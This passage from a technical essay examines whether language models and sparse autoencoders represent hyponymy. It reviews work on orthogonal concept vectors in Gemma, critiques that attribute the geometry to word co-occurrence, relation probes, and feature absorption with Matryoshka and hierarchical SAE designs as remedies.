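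These objections apply to components that are either present or absent and that together define a word. Vectors can vary by degree, and a model does not need definitions. Models might therefore fit a weaker version of the theory, in which the representation of a specific word contains that of a more general word plus something extra.

### Bird as animal plus a refinement

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, propose a geometric version of this idea. They studied the last step of a model's computation, in which it compares its final activation vector $\lambda(x)$ with an output vector $\gamma(y)$ for every token $y$ in its vocabulary:

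$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\lambda(x)^{\top}\gamma(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\lambda(x)^{\top}\gamma(y'))}$$

Each token has a single output vector, which is the same in every context. In Gemma 2B, the main model they tested (and an older one than Gemma 2), the vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and each vector has 2,048 numbers. Before comparing the vectors, they applied a transformation known as whitening:

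$$g(y) = \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma])$$

The transformation subtracts the average vector and rescales the space so that the vocabulary's vectors vary equally in every direction. A matching change to $\lambda(x)$ leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

Park and colleagues treat a concept $w$ as a set of tokens $Y(w)$. A concept $z$ is subordinate to $w$ if $Y(z) \subseteq Y(w)$. For example, *bird* is subordinate to *animal* because the words for birds are among the words for animals. A direction represents *animal* if adding it to the final activation vector makes words for animals more likely without changing anything else, including how likely words for birds are relative to words for mammals.

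This requirement has a strong consequence. If *dog* had a larger dot product with the animal direction than *cat* does, then moving in that direction would make *dog* more likely relative to *cat*. So every word for an animal must have the same dot product with it. With a suitable choice of origin, all other words have a dot product of zero. Park and colleagues use this shared value to give the direction a length, which makes it a vector $\ell_w$ with

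$$\ell_w^{\top} g(y) = \begin{cases} \lVert \ell_w \rVert^2 & \text{if } y \in Y(w) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They then prove that if such vectors exist for a concept and its subordinate, the difference between the two is at right angles to the general one:

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \perp (\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{animal}})$$

The vector for *bird* is the vector for *animal* plus an orthogonal refinement. If the refinement weren't orthogonal to the *animal* vector, a push toward *animal* would also change how likely birds are compared with other animals. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of the *bird* vector is the squared length of the *animal* vector plus that of the refinement. More specific concepts thus have longer vectors, much as hyponyms have more meaning components.

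The match with componential analysis is only partial. A marker such as *male* recurs in many words, but the refinement for *bird* separates birds from other animals and may not appear anywhere else, so it is more like a distinguisher. In earlier work, the same group represented the contrast in pairs like *man* and *woman* or *king* and *queen* as a single direction, which is closer to a marker.

### The WordNet tests

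To test the theory, Park and colleagues gathered all the words at or below each WordNet synonym set in the hierarchy, including plurals and verb tenses. They kept the 593 noun sets and 364 verb sets that had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary.

For each set, they estimated a concept vector from 70 percent of its words and tested it on the rest. The theory predicts a score of 1 for words in the set and 0 for other words. The held-out words averaged close to 1, and random words averaged close to 0. When they shuffled the output vectors among the tokens, the held-out words' scores dropped to about 0. Much like a control task for a probe, the shuffle shows that the method can't find a working vector for just any collection of words. They got similar results for nouns in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

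They also calculated what happens when the model moves along the difference between two concepts. The figures are average changes in the log odds between a word from one concept and a word from the other:

| Vector added | Change in that contrast | Contrast at a lower level | Change in the lower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| From plant to animal | 5.13 | Mammal or reptile | -0.06 |
| From fluid to solid | 9.83 | Crystal or food | 0.38 |
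| From scientist to contestant | 14.42 | Athlete or player | -0.15 |

On average the lower contrast hardly changes, as the theory predicts, but individual pairs of words vary more. For mammals and reptiles the standard deviation is 1.22, enough to change the odds between two words by a factor of more than three. So the model doesn't represent *dog* and *cat* as animals to exactly the same degree. Park and colleagues had expected such differences in a trained model.

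These changes follow directly from the output vectors and do not depend on the input text. They describe the last step of the computation and do not show how earlier layers represent animals. Park and colleagues call the geometry of the internal layers an important open question, because their whitening method works only at the end of the model.

### How much orthogonality comes for free

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the results are trivial. The post repeats the method with sets of emotion words, with categories made of unrelated objects, and with an untrained model's random output vectors, and the plots look much the same each time.

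A small example shows why. Suppose that *sandwich*, *France* and *running* have output vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$ of length 1, all at right angles to each other. If we invent a category that contains all three, its concept vector is their average, $m = (a + b + c)/3$. The category that contains only *sandwich* has the vector $a$. Then

$$m^{\top}(a - m) = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 0$$

The "refinement" is exactly orthogonal to the "parent", even though the category is nonsense. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* uses made-up words and sums the vectors instead of averaging them. This equation fails with sums, but the argument works with averages. Real output vectors are not exactly orthogonal, because there are far more tokens than dimensions. But random vectors with 2,048 dimensions are nearly orthogonal, and whitening brings trained vectors closer to orthogonal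 too.

Park replied that the emotions plot was made without estimating a vector for *joy*. When he estimated one from the same word lists, the cosine between *sadness* and the difference between *sadness* and *joy* was 0.68. A cosine of 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction, so the two were far from perpendicular. But he agreed that the original paper had too few baselines, and the later version adds several.

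One baseline replaces each concept's parent with a random concept, and the cosine between parent and refinement is then far from zero. This can be expected of unrelated vectors. If $u$ and $v$ have equal length and are at right angles, the cosine between $u - v$ and $v$ is about -0.71. So the baseline shows that a child's vector contains its true parent's vector, but the nonsense category above also passes that test, just because its members overlap.

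To reduce the overlap, Park and colleagues also ran a baseline in which they estimated each concept from its own random 70 percent of words, so the words used for *bird* were no longer all among those used for *animal*. Orthogonality then broke down with shuffled output vectors, where the cosine fell to around -0.2, but the cosine stayed near zero with the real ones. This suggests that even bird words that were not used to estimate the *animal* vector share something with other animal words.

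That is a real result about meaning, and together with the held-out words it shows that not everything here is trivial. But right angles alone are weak evidence, and they also depend on the whitening. Park and colleagues found that without it, the refinements are no longer orthogonal to their parents.

### Hierarchy from word co-occurrence

Even if the hierarchy is real, the model may not have anything devoted to hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive the same kind of geometry from how often words appear near each other. They start from a measure of association between words $i$ and $j$:

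$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding the two words close together, and $P_i P_j$ is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. The measure is 0 for unrelated words and can't exceed 2. Nava and Wyart counted pairs up to 16 words apart in English Wikipedia, giving closer pairs more weight. On average, the association falls as the number of steps $d$ between two words in the WordNet hierarchy rises, and this curve fits it well:

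$$f(d) = 1.967\, e^{-1.235 d}$$

Each extra step multiplies the association by about 0.29. The curve gives 1.967 for a word with itself, then 0.572, 0.166, 0.048 and 0.014 for one to four steps.

Word2vec, a method from 2013, learns one vector per word from co-occurrence. The dot products between its vectors approximate the matrix $M$, so the vectors differ mainly along the eigenvectors of $M$. An eigenvector here is a pattern of positive and negative values over the words that multiplication by $M$ only scales, by a factor called the eigenvalue $\lambda$. The word vectors vary more along patterns with larger eigenvalues.

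Seven words can illustrate a hierarchy, with *organism* at the top, *plant* and *animal* below it, *flower* and *tree* below *plant*, and *bird* and *fish* below *animal*.

The first pattern is 1 for *flower*, -1 for *tree* and 0 for everything else. Every other word is equally far from *flower* and *tree*, so their contributions to it cancel. *Flower* gets $f(0) - f(2) = 1.967 - 0.166$, or about 1.80, and *tree* gets about -1.80. The result is the original pattern multiplied by about 1.80, which is therefore its eigenvalue. By symmetry, the split between *bird* and *fish* has the same eigenvalue.

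For the split between plants and animals, let *plant* have the value $p$ and let *flower* and *tree* have the value $q$. *Animal* then has $-p$, *bird* and *fish* have $-q$, and *organism* has 0. The distances give one equation for *plant* and one for *flower*:

$$\begin{aligned} [f(0) - f(2)]\,p + 2[f(1) - f(3)]\,q &= \lambda p \\ [f(1) - f(3)]\,p + [f(0) + f(2) - 2f(4)]\,q &= \lambda q \end{aligned}$$

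With the numbers filled in, these become

$$\begin{aligned} 1.801\,p + 1.047\,q &= \lambda p \\ 0.524\,p + 2.105\,q &= \lambda q \end{aligned}$$

The larger solution is $\lambda \approx 2.71$, with $p$ and $q$ of the same sign. So the word vectors differ more between plants and animals than between flowers and trees. The plant-animal difference is larger because six words contribute to it, and words on the same side reinforce each other.

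Only one pattern has a larger eigenvalue, about 3.47, and it doesn't separate any of the seven words because it has the same sign for all of them. A pattern that mostly contrasts *organism* with the four most specific words has an eigenvalue of about 1.73, just below the finer splits at about 1.80. This gap is small enough that irregularities in real text could easily mix these patterns. Nava and Wyart prove that coarse splits precede finer ones in any full binary tree if the association is positive and falls with distance, so the result doesn't depend on this particular curve.

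To test the theory, Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words from WordNet for each of 21 starting words, and compared the predicted patterns with those in real vectors. Both word2vec-style vectors and Gemma 2B's output vectors matched the predictions much better than shuffled ones did. They also built artificial vectors from the fitted curve alone and ran Park and colleagues' test on them. The refinements were again nearly orthogonal to their parents, though with more scatter.

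This makes a good case that co-occurrence is enough to produce the geometry, but a less convincing one that it did so in Gemma. The derivation applies to word2vec, and Nava and Wyart say that extending it to language model training remains a challenge. Their conclusion that the organization may be useful for a model's function "but is not driven by it" seems stronger than the evidence supports.

The results also do not apply directly to SAE features. Nava and Wyart filtered out ambiguous words so that each remaining word had one WordNet sense, whereas SAEs are trained on ordinary text, where *plant* can also mean a factory. SAE features also usually come from internal layers rather than output vectors. When Nava and Wyart tested the middle layers of Gemma 2B and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on single words, the match with the hierarchy was still better than chance but much weaker.

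### Probing for relations between words

A hierarchy of word vectors doesn't show that a model represents the relation between two particular words. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, tested for such relations more directly in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They took 1,000 pairs from WordNet for each of four relations: synonymy (*happy* and *joyful*), antonymy (*happy* and *sad*), hypernymy and hyponymy. They added 1,000 unrelated pairs and put every pair into three neutral sentences, such as "Consider A and B together".

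At each layer they averaged the activation vectors over the whole sentence and trained a linear probe to choose among the five classes. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.20. No word appeared in both the training and the test data, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorizing that *animal* is usually the general term. These are the accuracies at each model's best layer:

| Relation | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
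|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Hyponymy | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Hypernymy | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Synonymy | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| No relation | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

The larger model does better on everything. The best result is for antonymy, which is surprising because antonyms appear in similar contexts and are therefore hard to tell from synonyms by co-occurrence alone. Diera and Scherp found that the probe distinguishes the two relations in GPT-2 and Llama, while the cosine similarity between the words' vectors barely does. Spelling may have helped the probe, because many antonyms in WordNet differ only by a prefix, as *ability* and *inability* do. A probe could learn to recognize such pairs without any information about opposite meanings.

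The accuracy also depends on the wording. Averaged over Llama's layers and the four relations, it was 0.72 with the original sentences, 0.47 with the unfamiliar sentence "A occurs with B", and 0.55 with the bare pair of words. Accuracy was higher at the best layer for each wording, so the information may still be there in a form the probe decodes less reliably.

### Reversing the word order

To distinguish hypernymy from hyponymy, a probe must detect which word is more general. Diera and Scherp reversed the two words in each sentence and swapped the correct answers. If the probe had learned the direction of the relation, its accuracy should have stayed the same.

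For Llama 3.1, accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.81 on the hypernymy pairs and from 0.89 to 0.65 on the hyponymy pairs, but stayed at 0.91 on the unrelated pairs. In the two smaller models, accuracy also fell more for hyponymy (by 0.24 or more) than for hypernymy (by 0.08 or 0.09). So part of what the probe learned depended on the particular pairs or their order.

Diera and Scherp conclude that models represent hypernymy more robustly than hyponymy. I am less sure which direction is favored, because the paper's examples are inconsistent. Its list of relations gives *dog* followed by *animal* as an example of hypernymy, but its description of the reversal test gives *animal* followed by *dog*. The hypernymy and hyponymy sets also contain different word pairs, and one set may have been harder to reverse. The result does show that the probe had not learned one relation that works equally well in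 both directions.

### Adding and removing 256 features

Diera and Scherp then asked whether a small group of SAE features carries each relation. They trained probes on SAE features and, for each relation, ranked the features by the size of their weights in the probe. For Llama 3.1 they used the top 256 out of 32,768. In one test they added these features to sentences with unrelated words, and in another they removed them from sentences with related words:

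| Relation | Net switch to the relation after adding features (%) | Correct answers lost after removing features (% of all pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 79 | 62 |
| Hyponymy | 75 | 41 |
| Hypernymy | 69 | 35 |
| Synonymy | 66 | 24 |

Random sets of 256 features had less than a tenth of the effect. In GPT-2, even the top-ranked features had little effect, with at most 9 percent of cases switching after addition and 14 percent lost after removal.

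These percentages describe the probe's answers, and the model's own predictions played no part in them. The probe's score for a relation $t$ is a weighted sum of feature activities $c_i$:

$$s_t = \sum_i w_{t,i}\, c_i + b_t$$

Setting feature $i$ to zero changes the score by exactly $-w_{t,i}c_i$. Diera and Scherp picked the features with the largest weights, so changing them was bound to have a large effect on the score, whether or not Llama uses them. Random features mostly have smaller weights, so their weaker effect is unsurprising too. Diera and Scherp say they make no claim about the tokens the model would predict.

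To test the model, researchers could put the altered activity back into Llama, let the later layers run, and see whether the model still completes "A beagle is a kind of" with *dog*. Solinsky and Pakhomov ran this kind of test on plural features and found that removing them changed which verb the model was more likely to produce.

Diera and Scherp also suggest that Llama stores hypernymy redundantly, since adding the features has a larger effect than removing them. But the difference between the two effects is 34 points for both hypernymy and hyponymy, and larger for synonymy. Their claim depends more on the probe's margin, which is how far the correct relation scores above the next-highest one. Removing features reduced the standardized margin by 0.94 for hyponymy and 0.18 for hypernymy.

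Whatever the right explanation, "hypernymy" would be a poor label for any one of the 256 features. A label should let a reader predict when a feature will be active, and a feature that contributes a small share of a relation's score may be active on many sentences where the relation is absent. For example, it might respond to abstract nouns, which would help a probe because general terms are often abstract. The relation could well be spread over more than 256 features, because that was the size of the smallest set tried that had at least 90 percent of the effect of the largest set allowed, which had 327.

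Hypernymy is also an awkward label for a feature, because it holds between two words, while a feature has a single activation value at each token. A feature could respond to *animal* when *dog* came earlier in the sentence, but the probe used averages over the sentence, so it can't show whether any feature does this. "Kinds of animal" is a more plausible label, because it describes a set of words that could each activate the feature.

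### Fields, taxonomies and shared contexts

*Red* and *green* should have similar vectors whether representations encode semantic fields, taxonomies or shared contexts, because the words divide up one area of meaning, are both kinds of color, and appear in similar sentences. Park and colleagues found that concepts with the same parent, like *bird* and *mammal*, have similar vectors, which is compatible with all three possibilities.

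Word pairs on which the three accounts disagree would be more informative. *Dye* and *color*, for example, are related only loosely, as members of the same semantic field. A leash is not a kind of dog, but the two words often appear together, probably more often than *mammal* and *dog*. Nava and Wyart's curve is an average over distances in WordNet, so it doesn't show how such associates compare with true hyponyms. A good test would match pairs for co-occurrence and vary only the relation. If *crimson* and *color* then looked no different from *dye* and *color*, we would have little reason to think the model encodes a taxonomy.

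On present evidence, it is safest to say that representations encode loose semantic fields. Words from the same broad branch of WordNet group together in the output vectors, although few of BERT's clusters matched WordNet's categories. The evidence for strict hyponymy is weaker, because co-occurrence can reproduce the orthogonal refinements and probes are inconsistent at identifying which word is the more general one.

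To find hierarchy inside the model, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, learn a linear map from a specific concept's vector in an earlier layer to its parent's vector in a later one. Unlike Park and colleagues' method, this works for names that span several tokens. They also distinguish recovering or steering a parent concept from a stricter test of whether changing one concept has consistent effects on the rest of the hierarchy. A model could fail the stricter test even if its parent concepts can be recovered and steered, for example if an edit changed a bird to a fish but the model still represented it as having feathers.

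One of their examples is *Babe Ruth* as a member of *baseball player*. This treats a named person as a kind of player, much as `[:field musician:]` does with musicians' names. A map that works for both relations would help find categories, but it wouldn't show that the model distinguishes kinds from individuals.

Context is a further complication because it changes different words' vectors in different ways. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) measured how the vectors of about 1,000 words moved in 23 models when the words went from a neutral sentence to sentences about their category, their typical situation and other aspects. The most important direction accounted for only 7 to 15 percent of the variation in movement. It would have accounted for nearly all of it if a context moved every word in the same way. Concrete words moved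 in more consistent directions than abstract ones.

So the vector for *bird* in a sentence differs from a fixed *bird* vector by more than a shift that all words share. The neat arrangement of output vectors may not carry over to the activations that SAEs decompose. Hu and colleagues also report that co-occurrence can't fully explain why different models represent concepts similarly. Something besides shared context may therefore shape these representations, though the result concerns agreement between models, not hyponymy.

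Park and colleagues conclude that an SAE might have trouble telling apart separate features for *animal*, *mammal* and *bird*. These features would point in similar directions, because the vectors for mammals and birds both contain the vector for animals. (Absorption is one example of such a failure.) They suggest looking instead for *animal* and for the refinements, such as whatever *bird* adds to *animal*. These would be cleanly separated and, they argue, just as easy to interpret.

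Labels for the refinements would need some care. "Birds" would be wrong for a feature that represents only the difference between birds and other animals, because another feature represents what birds share with mammals. Plain English can express this difference as "what sets birds apart from other animals", but a semantic regex can't because it has no negation.

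## Whether sparse features behave like general and specific terms

*Animal* is a more general term than *dog*, so a feature labeled "animals" should respond to every dog. SAE features often don't follow this pattern. A feature may respond to cats, horses and birds but not to dogs, because a separate dog feature responds to them instead, which is called absorption. SAE training rewards absorption, and it can happen even when the language model itself represents dogs as animals. Newer SAE designs reduce it, but so far the hierarchies they learn only loosely resemble a linguist's taxonomy.

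### Why training rewards absorption

Suppose that 25 percent of tokens involve an animal and 5 percent involve a dog, and that every dog token is also an animal token. The animal feature can either respond to dogs or skip them:

| | Animal feature active (%) | Dog feature active (%) | Active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No absorption | 25 | 5 | 0.30 |
| Absorption | 20 | 5 | 0.25 |

When the general feature doesn't fire on dogs, the code is sparser, which lowers the SAE's loss as long as the reconstruction doesn't get worse. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) proves that the reconstruction doesn't have to get worse.

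Let $a$ be the direction for animals and $d$ the direction for whatever sets dogs apart from other animals, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The activation vector is $a$ for a cat and $a + d$ for a dog. Without absorption, the two features have the directions $a$ and $d$, and a dog activates both. With full absorption, the dog feature's direction in the decoder becomes $a + d$, so it can rebuild the whole vector alone. The encoder direction for the animal feature becomes $a - d$. It still gives 1 for a cat, but for a dog it gives

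$$(a - d)^{\top}(a + d) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

There are also intermediate cases. If $\delta$ is the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1, the animal feature has the encoder direction $a - \delta d$ and the dog feature has the decoder direction $d + \delta a$. The animal feature's coefficient on a dog is then $1 - \delta$, and the reconstruction is exact for any $\delta$:

$$(1 - \delta)\,a + (d + \delta a) = a + d$$

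The average sum of the coefficients, which the sparsity penalty is based on, is

$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (2 - \delta) = 0.30 - 0.05\,\delta$$

More absorption therefore always lowers the loss. The proof allows decoder directions of any length, whereas many SAEs fix the length at 1. The direction $a + d$ has length 1.41, so in those SAEs the dog feature would need a coefficient of 1.41 to make up for the shortening. The sum under full absorption would then be about 0.27 instead of 0.25, which is still less than 0.30. SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest coefficients don't penalize this sum, but absorption helps them too, because it frees one of the $k$ places for another feature.

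Absorption makes the obvious labels for both features misleading. "Animals" is too broad for the first feature, and "dogs" leaves out that the second also supplies the general animal direction.

### From a toy model to Gemma 2

Chanin and colleagues first trained a small SAE on artificial data with four concepts, two of which occurred at the example's rates of 25 and 5 percent. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the 5 percent concept occurred only with the 25 percent one, the SAE learned the absorbing solution for that pair and still recovered the other two.

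Small changes to the data produced partial absorption. When the general concept varied in strength, its feature had a coefficient in a typical case of 1.00 without the specific concept and 0.22 with it. If the general concept was a little weaker than usual, the feature switched off completely. Partial absorption also appeared when the specific concept occurred without the general one 5 percent of the time, so the pattern doesn't require a perfect hierarchy.

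In their experiments on a real model, the researchers used first letters because anyone can check which letter a word begins with. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and trained a probe for each letter. They then looked for the SAE feature closest to each probe. On average, no SAE's features identified first letters as well as the probes did.

In one dictionary, feature 6510 looks like a good "starts with S" feature, with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't respond to *short*. Feature 1085 responds to *short* and variants such as *SHORT*, and most people would label it "the word *short*". Its direction also contains a small component of the "starts with S" direction. Feature 1085 is so active on *short* that it contributes about as much of that direction as feature 6510 would if it were active.

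Switching off feature 1085 greatly weakened Gemma's prediction that *short* starts with S. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, switching off the feature no longer had a significant effect. So Gemma had the information and used it, but the SAE described the model incompletely.

Their absorption rate is the number of clear cases like this one divided by the number of tokens the probe classifies correctly. A case counts only if none of the main features for the letter activate and one other feature, partly aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect on the answer. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. The rate is probably an underestimate because it excludes partial absorption and cases in which several features together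 replace the main ones. The test stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B because by then attention has moved the information about the letter to another token.

These experiments concern spelling rather than hyponymy, but the proof also applies to pairs like *dog* and *animal*, because it only requires that the specific concept never occurs without the general one. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example closer to word meaning. In a small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 features had one for female words, including *she*, *girl*, *Lily* and *Sue*. In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer responded to *Lily*, which now had its own feature. In the terms of componential analysis, the feature looks like the component *female* but does not respond to a word that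 has this component.

### Splitting without gaps

In feature splitting, several specific features in a larger dictionary replace a general feature in a smaller one. One of the Gemma dictionaries, for example, has separate features for words starting with lowercase *l* and capital *L*. Similarly, a punctuation feature might split into features for commas, periods and question marks.

After a clean split, each feature can have an accurate label, but there is no feature for the general concept. A search for "punctuation" might therefore find nothing even if the model uses that concept. Absorption is harder to notice because a feature for the general concept seems to exist, and its most active examples all fit the label.

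Chanin and colleagues tested for splitting by training probes on a growing number of SAE features. They counted a concept as split if adding a second feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. The two features for L met this threshold, while for N a single feature did nearly as well as several.

The three apostrophe features that Cunningham and colleagues found could be an example of either absorption or splitting. If the broadest one is meant to represent apostrophes in general, then the features for *we'll* and *don't* have absorbed some of its cases. If it is meant to represent only the remaining uses of the apostrophe, the SAE has split the concept in three. The SAE's loss is the same under both descriptions, so the choice depends on which general category the person writing the labels had in mind.

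### Nested dictionaries

The best-known repair is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann and colleagues train several dictionaries at once, each of which contains all the smaller ones. In their main experiment on Gemma 2 2B, the smallest had 2,048 features and the largest 65,536. Each dictionary has to rebuild the activation vector without help from the features outside it. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features, the main part of the loss is

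$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_m \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

Suppose the animal feature is in the smallest dictionary and the dog feature is only in the larger ones. If the animal feature activates on a dog, the smallest dictionary fails to reconstruct only $d$, and its squared error is 1. If the animal feature doesn't activate, the dictionary fails to reconstruct $a + d$, and the error is 2. An animal feature that skips dogs now increases the error, so the features in the smallest dictionary tend to stay general.

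Bussmann and colleagues compared this design with a standard SAE of the same size, using the first-letter test. Both had an average of 40 active features per token:

| | Standard SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained (%) | 72 | 70 |

This is a large improvement for a small loss in reconstruction, though training took about 50 percent longer. But the automatic labels for the two designs got similar scores. As with OpenAI's neuron labels, such scores rarely show when a label is too broad.

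Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) point out in *Feature Hedging* that nested dictionaries create another problem. The inner dictionaries are in effect very small SAEs, and small SAEs mix related concepts together, which they call hedging. They trained an SAE with one feature on artificial data with the same 25 and 5 percent rates. The feature's direction was mostly the general concept, plus about a quarter as much of the specific one. An "animals" feature of this kind would respond to all animals, but about a quarter more strongly to dogs. In real SAEs, hedging decreased as the dictionary grew but was still present at 65,536 features. Giving the nested dictionaries different weights in the loss improved the balance between hedging and absorption but eliminated neither. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nested training doesn't guarantee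 the same useful features from one run to the next.

### Features with small dictionaries of their own

A Matryoshka SAE encourages general features but has no record of which specific features belong to which general one. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build this relation into the SAE. Their design follows from the geometry that Park and colleagues proposed, in which the vector for a specific concept is the general vector plus a refinement. Each top-level feature $j$ has a small SAE attached to it, with 16 or 64 subfeatures:

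$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in K} \left( z_j d_j + s_j(x) \right)$$

Here $K$ is the set of the most active top-level features, $z_j$ is the activity of feature $j$, $d_j$ is its direction, and $s_j(x)$ is the output of its small SAE, which can use only one subfeature at a time. The small SAE runs only if feature $j$ is active, so a corgi subfeature cannot be active without its dog feature. This rules out full absorption within a family, though one top-level feature could still absorb part of another.

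Muchane and colleagues trained the design on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in many languages. It rebuilt the activations better than standard SAEs with the same number of top-level features and needed little extra computation. Its absorption rate on the first-letter test was also lower, and rose more slowly as the dictionary grew.

Another test compared English sentences with their translations. In the new design, an English sentence and its French translation shared about 3.8 of their eight most active features at the last token, compared with 3.1 in a standard SAE. The other language pairs showed similar gains. The new design therefore had fewer duplicate features for different languages, although most of the top features still differed between English and French.

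The learned families are less like a taxonomy than the design suggests. A top-level feature for marriage has subfeatures for divorce and engagement, neither of which is a kind of marriage. Another, for the Bay Area, has a subfeature for Stanford, which is a place within it. The question-word feature, with subfeatures for *what*, *where* and *who*, is a better case of hyponymy. Overall, these examples look more like loose semantic fields, each with a general topic and some of its common aspects. An accurate label for the divorce subfeature would be "divorce, within the topic of marriage" rather than "kind of marriage".

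### Requirements from taxonomy research

Examples like these can't show how often a hierarchy makes sense. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, drew up seven requirements, based partly on research into taxonomies and semantic networks (diagrams that link concepts by relations such as "is a"). Their running example has "tennis" as the parent, or general feature, and "tennis racket" as its child:

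| Requirement | What it means in the example |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | People can understand both features |
| Abstractness | "Tennis" is the more general of the two |
| Sibling similarity | "Tennis racket" resembles the other children of "tennis" |
| Activation implication | "Tennis" is active whenever "tennis racket" is |
| Activation dominance | "Tennis" is usually at least as active as "tennis racket" |
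| Frequent refinement | When "tennis" is active, at least one of its children often is too |
| Conditional correlation | "Tennis" becomes more active as its children do |

These requirements deliberately cover more than hyponymy, so they include pairs like "tennis racket" and "tennis", even though a racket is not a kind of tennis. A feature's abstractness was measured by how varied the images that activate it are, with more variety taken to mean a more general feature. On the known hierarchy of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, this measure rated the parent category as more general than the child in 94 percent of cases.

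They then tested six types of SAE, including a standard one, two Matryoshka designs and the hierarchical SAE, using only image data. Two sets of activations came from the image models CLIP and DINOv2. The third came from Gemma 4 E2B, a language model that also accepts images, as it processed parts of pictures.

Most of the hierarchies had only two levels. In the standard SAE for CLIP, about 80 of the 2,120 features in the hierarchy were at the third level or deeper. The exception was a Matryoshka design that varies the number of active features instead of the size of the dictionary. It had 1,147 of 3,341 features at those levels. The design that Bussmann and colleagues had used on text learned mostly abstract features, and its ordering of parents and children was close to random.

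Grandien and colleagues also found what they call soft absorption, in which the parent stays active but weakens as its children become stronger. The average correlation between parents and children was positive for every type of SAE, but each type had many families in which it was negative. Some of these negative correlations may be harmless. An image can contain an obvious egg without making it clear that a chicken laid it, so "egg" can reasonably be more active than "chicken".

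The hierarchical SAE scored near 0 on abstractness, where a random ordering would score 0.5. It is more likely that many subfeatures had no clear meaning than that nearly all of them were more general than their parents. The subfeatures' images had almost nothing in common, which the measure counts as a sign of generality. The result does not directly contradict the gains on text, because the image version had only 361 top-level features and Muchane and colleagues used many thousands.

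Two examples from CLIP show different ways a plausible hierarchy can mislead. A feature for birds has angels among its children, probably because of the wings. Another feature covers swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables. Swimming pools and billiards tables look quite different, but CLIP learned from images with captions, and both go with the English word *pool*. The feature's apparent generality therefore comes partly from one string having two unrelated senses.

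### The nearest evidence from text

No one seems to have run all seven tests on text. The closest study is *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-2 Small. It begins with the usual way of finding a hierarchy, in which one feature counts as the parent of another if the first is active nearly every time the second is.

This rule produces false parents. One GPT-2 feature responds mainly to words about time, such as *today* and *morning*. The rule counts a feature for *Republican* and *Democrat* among its children, because the time feature is weakly active on those words. Another feature is active on about 20 percent of all tokens without any clear meaning, so the rule makes it a parent of almost any other feature. The rule also misses true parents when there is absorption. If the animal feature isn't active on dogs, it can't qualify as the parent of the dog feature. Grandien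 and colleagues built most of their hierarchies with a similar rule, so their results leave out most pairs with full absorption.

Cao and colleagues therefore add a condition on the features' directions. They train a probe to detect the tokens on which the child is active and take its direction, $d^*$, as the true direction of the child's concept. If $d_p$ and $d_c$ are the decoder directions of parent and child, the score is

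$$S = \min\left(d^{*\top} d_c,\; d^{*\top} d_p\right)$$

The score is high only if both features point toward the concept. The time feature fails this condition for the political words. In terms of componential analysis, the usual rule requires only that the child's set of tokens lie inside the parent's. The new condition also requires the two to share some content, and a hyponym should satisfy both.

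They also built an SAE that assigns each child to a parent during training. It learned substantially more pairs that met both conditions than the standard, Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs did, and its absorption rate was about as low as the Matryoshka SAE's. But many of its features were never active, and some of its assigned pairs still failed the new condition.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, tested real hyponyms, using families of nouns from WordNet and SAEs for Pythia-160M. They use "absorption" in another sense, for a dictionary that keeps a single direction for a whole family and has no separate features for its members. They calculate when this would be the cheaper option. If $k$ members of a family are active at once, each differing from the shared direction by an amount $\alpha$, and each active feature costs $\lambda$, then the single direction is cheaper when

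$$\alpha^2 k + \lambda \le \lambda k$$

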